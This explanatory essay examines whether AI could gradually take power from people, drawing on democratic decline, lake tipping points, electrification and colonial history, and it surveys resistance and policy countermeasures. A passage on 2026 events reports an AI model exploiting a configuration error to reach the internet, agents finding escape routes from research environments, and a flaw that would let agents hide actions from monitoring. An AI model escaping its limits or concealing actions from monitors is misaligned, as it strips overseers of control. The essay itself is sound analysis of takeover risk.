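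The decline is usually gradual. Hungary's score fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, or about 0.03 a year, while its government weakened the checks on its own power and restricted the press. Nord and colleagues write that autocratising countries have typically taken about a decade to fall very far. They regard the United States as an exception. Its score has dropped by 0.22 since 2023, and they compare the speed of its decline in 2025 to that of some coups, though they rate its elections as largely unaffected. According to Re: Russia, the V-Dem researcher Staffan Lindberg says the present wave is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less violent.

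Gradual decline is hard to recognise while it is happening. V-Dem, a project with thousands of experts, counts a country as autocratising once yearly changes of more than 0.01 have added up to more than 0.1. Cambodia's decline began in 2015, but V-Dem took about ten years to be reasonably sure of it and first listed the country in its 2026 report. Nobody collects comparable data on how much influence people are losing to AI.

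Countries that become more autocratic often recover. V-Dem calls this a "U-turn" and lists ten countries that are making one, including Brazil and Poland. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) reports that 52% of autocratisation episodes since 1900 became U-turns, rising to 73% over the last 30 years. In about 90% of U-turns, democracy returned to its earlier level or exceeded it.

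The current episodes look worse. Of the 44 autocratising countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of these have already become autocracies. This count overstates how often a decline ends in autocracy because it leaves out countries that recently recovered, such as Brazil and Poland. But it also includes several countries whose decline has only just begun and could still end in autocracy. Countries can also leave the list without recovering, as Russia and Türkiye did when their autocracies became stable.

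The political scientist Carolina Plescia told the University of Vienna's magazine Rudolphina that people need to act early, because reversal becomes much harder once institutions are damaged. This supports the view that people become less able to resist as they lose influence, though the high rate of U-turns shows that they often keep enough influence to reverse the loss.

Some political scientists doubt that the worldwide decline of democracy is as large as V-Dem's scores suggest. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade in more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic in their ratings. This doubt concerns the global trend more than clear cases such as Hungary.

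The comparison with AI is weakest where nobody is in control. Autocratisation usually has a leader at its centre, whom opponents can name, sue and vote out. If people instead lost influence because ministries and companies followed AI recommendations, elections and the press could stay free. A country might then keep a high V-Dem score while its voters decided less and less.

### Lakes that tip and do not tip back

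Ecosystems can change slowly for years and then rapidly within a season or two. In a clear, shallow lake, plants hold down the mud and shelter tiny animals that eat algae. When sewage and fertiliser add phosphorus, little seems to happen at first. Beyond some point, algae block the light, the plants die and the loose mud clouds the water further. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands changed this way around 1970, and lake managers later reduced its phosphorus. *Catastrophic Shifts in Ecosystems* (Scheffer et al., 2001) shows that the plants recovered only in the 1990s, after phosphorus fell well below the level at which they disappeared.

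Ecologists call this hysteresis. The state of the lake depends on its past as well as on the present pressure, so it is not enough to bring the pressure back to where it was when the lake tipped. In *Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change* (1999), Stephen Carpenter, Donald Ludwig and William Brock describe the process with an equation, which in simplified form is

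dP/dt = a − bP + P²/(1 + P²)

P is the amount of phosphorus in the water, and a is the amount that arrives each year. The lake loses phosphorus at rate b, as the phosphorus flows out or sinks to the bottom. The last term is the phosphorus that the mud releases, which rises steeply once the water is rich in phosphorus. If b is 0.52, the level where P stabilizes depends on the lake's starting state.

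| Yearly inflow (a) | P in a lake that was clear | P in a lake that was murky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The clear lake turns murky when the inflow passes about 0.074 and clears again only when the inflow drops below about 0.020, a cut of almost three quarters. If b is less than 0.50, the lake stays murky even with no inflow. The difference between a b of 0.52 and 0.50 would be very hard to measure in a real lake, but it determines whether clearing the lake is difficult or impossible. Only the impossible case would count as takeover under the definition used here.

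A single large change can also make a murky lake clear again. At an inflow of 0.04, lowering P just once from 1.25 to below about 0.66 would let the lake clear by itself. Lake managers try something similar by removing fish that stir up mud or eat the animals that graze on algae. Martin Søndergaard and colleagues reviewed more than 70 restoration projects, mostly in Denmark and the Netherlands, in *Lake Restoration* (2007). Removing fish often cleared the water at first, but the benefit tended to fade within about ten years. A society that wanted to take decisions back from AI might likewise achieve little by delegating slightly less. It might have to retrain staff and rebuild procedures in one large effort, and then keep working to preserve the change.

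Near a tipping point, a system should recover more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Ecologists have tested whether this slowdown can serve as an early warning. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to an American lake and compared it with an untouched lake nearby. They reported warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing. For *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017), Michael Pace and colleagues fertilised a lake until the signals appeared, then stopped, and the growing bloom of cyanobacteria subsided.

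In these experiments the researchers knew what change to expect and measured the lakes often. Ordinary monitoring has worked less well. In *Early Warning Signals Have Limited Applicability to Empirical Lake Data* (2023), Duncan O'Brien and colleagues analysed plankton records from lakes around the world and found that most indicators predicted abrupt changes no better than chance. Few of those changes were tipping points of the kind the theory describes. Thresholds may be fairly rare in ecosystems generally. Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) combined more than 4,600 measurements of how communities responded to environmental change and seldom detected any.

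Applying early-warning methods to AI would be harder still. They require many measurements of the same quantity while the pressure on a system changes slowly. A decade of annual surveys of human influence would provide only ten data points, and AI might change considerably between surveys. But unlike plankton, people can discuss a tipping point before they reach it and change course without waiting for a statistical signal.

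### Electric power and the speed of AI

Technologies can also take decades to show their full effect. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David argued that electrification did little for manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s. By then motors supplied slightly more than half of factory power.

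The delay came largely from how factories worked. A steam engine had turned a long shaft, and belts had carried power from the shaft to every machine. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shaft in place. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Many put this off until their old buildings wore out.

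People have taken up generative AI much faster than they took up personal computers. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached only about 20% after three years. But the economic effects of AI were slow to appear. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 to official records and found no significant change in pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied. They could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

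These studies describe people chatting with AI before agents like Luna could run a shop, so they are a poor guide to how quickly firms will reorganise around AI. They do show that wide use can come years before large effects. That delay may give governments time to prepare, but it also makes small effects now weak evidence of small effects later, just as factory productivity in 1910 gave little indication of how much electricity would eventually matter.

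The delay with AI will probably be shorter than it was with electricity, because a company can replace software without waiting for a building to wear out, and AI can help redesign the work. But checks, contracts and staff training still take time, and robots and data centres need factories and power lines. Electrification was also practically irreversible, since hardly any factory went back to shafts and belts. Almost nobody wanted to, though, and factory owners could still decide what to make.

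### How the English aristocracy lost power

Millidge's example of the landed aristocracy shows how power passes from one group to another, a process hidden in averages over thousands of companies or hundreds of states. In the 1870s, a few thousand families still owned most of the land in Britain, and landowners dominated both houses of parliament and most cabinets. Then railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain. The price of wheat in England fell by more than half between 1873 and 1894, and rents fell with it. By then, many industrialists were as rich as the great landowners.

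Britain's Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time to people who owed less to a local landlord. In 1894 it introduced a new tax on inherited estates, and the top rate rose from 8% that year to 40% by 1919. Historians disagree about how much land the old landed families sold after the First World War, but many of these families gave up large estates.

The aristocracy's slow decline still included a sharp confrontation. In 1909 the House of Lords, which the aristocracy dominated, rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes. The government fought two general elections over the issue in 1910, and the king agreed to appoint hundreds of new lords if necessary. The Lords then accepted the Parliament Act of 1911, which ended their power to block laws on taxation and allowed them only to delay most others.

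The aristocracy never regained its political position, but it kept much of its wealth. Guy Shrubsole estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. Aristocrats kept so much partly because the industrialists and voters who replaced them in power also owned property, or hoped to, and wanted courts that protected it. AI systems that displaced people might have no such reason to protect human property rights. The aristocracy's decline also made Britain more democratic, so it is as much an example of entrenched power giving way as a warning that owners can lose control.

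### How the East India Company came to rule Bengal

The English East India Company gained power gradually. It received its charter in 1600 and spent its first century and a half mainly as a trader, with a few fortified posts on the Indian coast. It went to war against the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, lost, and had to pay a fine. In 1717 the Mughal emperor exempted its trade in Bengal, one of the empire's richest provinces, from customs duties in return for a small annual payment. In 1765 a later emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring regions.

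Fighting made the last of these documents possible, so the Company's takeover was not just a slow one by contract. In 1756 the nawab, the ruler of Bengal, captured the Company's base at Calcutta after a dispute over its fortifications and its abuse of trading privileges. Robert Clive retook the city and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757 with about 3,000 men against some 50,000. He won largely because he had conspired with the nawab's general, Mir Jafar, who held back much of the army and became the next nawab. In 1764, at Buxar, the Company defeated a coalition that included the emperor, who granted it the tax rights the following year.

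The East India Company traded for over 150 years and then took control of Bengal in about eight. The years of trade mattered because they gave it money, forts, soldiers and allies among Indian bankers, but without the battles it might have remained a rich trading company. Bengal kept the form of its old government after the Company took power, with a nawab still in place after 1765 and Indian officials collecting taxes on the Company's behalf until 1772. The tax revenue helped pay for more soldiers, with which the Company conquered more territory, and researchers fear this kind of positive feedback from AI.

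The Company's dominance ended too. Parliament supervised it more closely from 1773, and the British government took over its territories after a large rebellion in 1857. For people in Bengal, this replaced one foreign ruler with another, and British rule lasted until 1947, 182 years after the Company gained the tax rights.

### What carries over to AI

In most of these cases, gradual change and sudden events occurred together. Droughts brought down states that had already grown fragile, and a constitutional crisis settled a question that had been open for decades. Electrification involved no such event, and some democracies have declined without one, but a completely smooth takeover of a whole civilisation would be unusual. Scenarios without a war, crash or disputed election probably omit the events that decide much of the outcome. Such events can also work in people's favour. South Korea's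 president tried and failed to impose martial law in 2024, and Nord and colleagues count the country among those that stopped autocratising.

Dominance ends often enough that an AI takeover should not be assumed to last. But the public does not always regain control when a ruler falls. Most companies that disappear are replaced by other companies, and the East India Company was replaced by the British Crown. Voters did gain from the decline of the aristocracy and from the recovery of democracies that had slid toward autocracy. If AI-run firms kept replacing one another, power might change hands every few years without returning to people. Forecasts about AI should therefore cover who would benefit if the first arrangement broke down.

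Believers in gradual disempowerment make a more basic reply to all this evidence, that every one of these systems still needed people. Industrialists needed workers, who used that leverage to demand the vote. Autocrats need officials and police, some of whom defect when an election goes badly. Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indians, and when a large part of its Bengal army mutinied in 1857, the company lost control of much of northern India within weeks. Even oil-funded states hire people to guard their wells. If AI could do all this work, there would be no historical example of people regaining power when their work was not needed.

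The objection is sound, but it weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. Strikes, mutinies and elections work largely because rulers need people. Rivalry between powerful groups, bad decisions, droughts and technical failure can cause breakdowns whether or not rulers need people, so AI-run institutions could still break down about as often as human ones. It is doubtful, though, whether people would be able to take over afterwards. The objection doesn't affect the evidence from lakes, since hysteresis doesn't depend on anyone's bargaining power, and that evidence also shows that a breakdown does not by itself restore the earlier state.

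The historical record should apply best during the transition, while AI systems still rely on people to build chips, repair power lines and enforce contracts, because people would then have much the same kinds of leverage as in the past. Their influence might decline for a decade before anyone could measure the decline, as democracy did in Cambodia. But most declines of democracy in the last 30 years reversed while officials, soldiers and voters could still refuse to cooperate.

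## What could slow or reverse the process

Declining democracies have often recovered because enough people saw what was happening and refused to go along with it. Jedlička faults the gradual scenarios for leaving out such opposition and argues that it can grow faster than the damage AI does. If a company blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, its workers may still turn against AI. Unions, parties and protest movements can then turn the workers' anger into demands.

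He adds that people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often try to win it back, which psychologists call reactance. But people also grow attached to machines. In one study he cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Such attachment could lead people to defend AI even if their livelihoods don't depend on it. However, the professionals whom AI displaces may organise better than the craftsmen of earlier centuries did.

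Differences between political systems could slow the process too. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and more social protection, while China's Communist Party closely controls the country's companies. If one of these societies started to lose control, the others could learn from it, although they would still have to compete with it.

Jedlička's main proposal is the "social singularity", a rupture that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or slow regulation does not qualify. Expecting the technological singularity could then prevent it, much as warnings about the year-2000 computer bug led companies to repair their software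 before it failed.

This is a good argument against a smooth decline, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that the gradual scenarios might unfold as described for a long time before any unrest. His idea is also hard to test in advance, because a backlash counts as a social singularity only if it succeeds.

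### What earlier resistance won

Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, the Swing Riots and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, but he says little about what they won.

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire most were stocking knitters, who objected to low pay and to shoddy goods made on a familiar kind of frame. Each frame still needed a knitter, and some employers raised wages, at least for a while. In Yorkshire the rebels were croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth by hand, and new machines could do their job. The croppers won almost nothing. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. According to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462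 in 1817, and by then more than a third of the croppers were out of work.

The Swing Riots began in Kent in 1830, when farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. The authorities tried nearly 2,000 people, hanged 19 and transported about 500 to Australia. Yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé conclude in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the riots were the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because the threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Wages also rose for a time.

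Southern England had far more of these labourers than it had winter work, so they were not scarce. But anyone could set fire to a haystack at night, and a threshing machine saved farmers little if they then had to pay poor relief to the men it replaced. The riots may also have affected politics. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places closer to the unrest gave more support to parliamentary reformers in the 1831 election. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, though most farm labourers had to wait until 1884.

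In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days. Their new contract barred studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, and made studios disclose any AI-generated material they gave writers. It left open whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts. The strike worked because studios could not make new shows without writers, and no AI system at the time could replace them. The contract lasted only three years, so writers have to defend these terms in each new negotiation as AI improves.

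The stocking knitters and the screenwriters had leverage because employers still needed them. The croppers had no such leverage and failed. The farm labourers are a partial exception, since they won because the machines were easy to sabotage and barely worth having. Opponents of AI would have neither advantage if it cost far less than human workers and ran in guarded buildings.

### The backlash of 2026

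Voting gives people leverage that doesn't depend on their work. In November 2026, Americans used it against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures in ten states, of which the industry lost all but one. Other counts differ, and some of the measures are only advisory. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030.

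Jedlička expects this kind of early reaction, though the voters' motives were mixed. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters thought AI does more harm than good, and those voters opposed a data centre in their community. But earlier CBS polling linked the scepticism to worries about the environment and resources. A cleaner data centre might satisfy many of these people without giving them more say over AI. Developers can also build in another state.

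AI companies have sometimes slowed their own development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to coordinate its pace. Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found several ways out, including some to the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

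Outsiders can't be sure how much safer OpenAI has become. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

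The pause was a quick corrective response to AI escaping its limits. It did nothing to counter delegation and may even have encouraged it, because a firm will trust an agent with more work if it reliably stays within its limits.

At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed a broader, voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On 3 December, the companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have independent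 board committees review their compliance by then.

Binding rules have been slower to arrive. At the start of December the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the bill's two authors is adding audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can veto what they pass.

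Some states have acted without Congress, with uneven results. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the industry asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices to the public while a company and the federal government were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A privacy group says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

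| Step | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Over after 11 days | No | Agents that escape their limits |
| White House accord | First deadlines on 31 December | No | Models that enter systems unexpectedly |
| Local data-centre measures | Most passed | Some are | Power, resources and the local area |
| California's law on advanced AI | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Catastrophic incidents |
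| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | If it passes | Catastrophic risks and incidents |

Most of these steps respond to sudden dangers. California's law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If people lost most of their influence over firms and ministries over a decade, there would be no such incident to report.

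### Slow adoption and loyal advisers

Laws against a gradual loss of human control might be less urgent if AI spreads slowly. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers can invent new methods quickly, but companies need time to build products and people need time to change how they work. Failures slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

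Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, such as setting its tasks, limiting its permissions and auditing the results. If they are right, people would keep some of their leverage because AI would still need them. Slow adoption would also give parliaments time to react.

A slow process can still cause large changes, however. The more important part of their argument is that people will keep the job of controlling AI. That prediction could fail if AI became better at auditing too, or if control shrank to approving whatever a system proposed. Companies also don't always establish control before they deploy AI. The Straits Times reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as concentrated power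 and democratic decline matter far more than the catastrophes that worry many other researchers.

A more optimistic argument is that AI may advance quickly but will take people's side. If assistants are loyal to their users, hundreds of millions of people will have an adviser that can notice a loss of influence and explain what to do about it. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could also negotiate for people where bargaining now costs too much. Suppose a data centre adds $50 a year to the power bills of 10,000 households. Together they lose $500,000 a year, but few will bother to organise if it takes $80 worth of each household's time. If their assistants can do it for $1 each, the households can demand compensation.

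But a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. The owner of Hammer Co. understood his situation and still replaced his staff. A negotiator also needs something to offer or withhold. The households can bargain only if the law or local politics gives them a way to obstruct the data centre, and even a brilliant assistant could get little for someone whose work, taxes and vote no longer mattered. Rich people and companies would also have assistants, and theirs would probably be better.

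The assistants would also have to be actually loyal to their users. Their makers could build them to favour the makers' own interests, and Oberman's model shows how an adviser that seeks approval might encourage dependence. Loyal assistants would help most while people still had jobs and votes that mattered, because they could show people how to use that leverage before it was gone.

### Countermeasures against gradual loss

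A first step would be to measure how much influence people still have. In the feedback model, this could raise the recovery rate, because people are more likely to win back influence if they know they have lost it. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that many proposed measures count how much people use AI without showing whether it weakens them. Programmers who let AI write all their code, for example, may simply be getting more done. The post suggests combining such figures with other evidence, such as interviews. An interviewer could ask the programmers whether they can still reject the AI's design, and what happened the last time they did. AI companies hold much of the relevant data, though, and may not want to share it.

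Governments could also require that people, rather than software, make certain decisions. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell recommends "strategic friction", which means putting people into a process at fixed points, where they would keep practising their skills and could refuse to continue. European data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone. Organisations could try to get around this by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

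Rules can require human review, but no court can make the employee doing it pay attention, and a firm that pays for careful review may lose business to foreign rivals that don't. Such rules should therefore work best in courts, welfare offices and police forces, which don't lose customers when review slows them down.

A tax on AI revenue would make replacing people slightly less profitable and could pay for their support. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a related fund to retrain workers and help employers keep staff. According to Crowell & Moring, it would draw on revenue from the depreciation of data-centre infrastructure. Retraining helps only while there is other work for people to do. A larger problem is that the more money a tax on AI raises, the more the government depends on AI companies. Drago and Laine compare this to dependence on oil.

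One answer would be to pay the money directly to citizens, as Alaska has done with part of its oil wealth since 1982. Residents expect the yearly payment and have reason to defend it. Even so, the governor cut it by about half in 2016 to help with a budget deficit.

Lawmakers could also stop AI systems from owning property, so that they could not build up wealth. Utah passed a law in 2024 that bars the state from recognising AI as a legal person. But AI might not need that status to control a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law could let software control a company with no human members. Even if a human owner remained, AI managers could still make all the important decisions. A ban on AI ownership would also not stop a few people from owning most of the AI. Antitrust law or wealth taxes would address that problem more directly.

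Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with AI-run institutions. A delegate could read every draft law, answer public consultations and tell a representative what the user wants. Crowell & Moring describe a bill that would create a commercial version by letting verified agents use major online platforms in a consumer's interest.

In politics, AI delegates could drown out the people they represent. The US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Officials who can't tell real opinions from invented ones have an excuse to ignore them all. Verifying identities would help, but it would not show whether citizens had read what their delegates wrote. If most hadn't, citizens would be handing over their political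 influence as well.

Many of these measures put whoever adopts them first at a disadvantage. An international agreement could reduce that disadvantage by holding rivals to the same measures, provided each could check that the others were complying. Inspectors would find it harder to count the decisions a ministry leaves to software than to count data centres. Even limits on computing power are hard to enforce. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the US government was still trying to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A limit on computing power would also only slow the process, because people could keep handing decisions to existing systems.

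Governments may find it easier to agree on particular decisions that must stay with people. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not legally binding, and it leaves each country free to let AI prepare the information used to make that decision.
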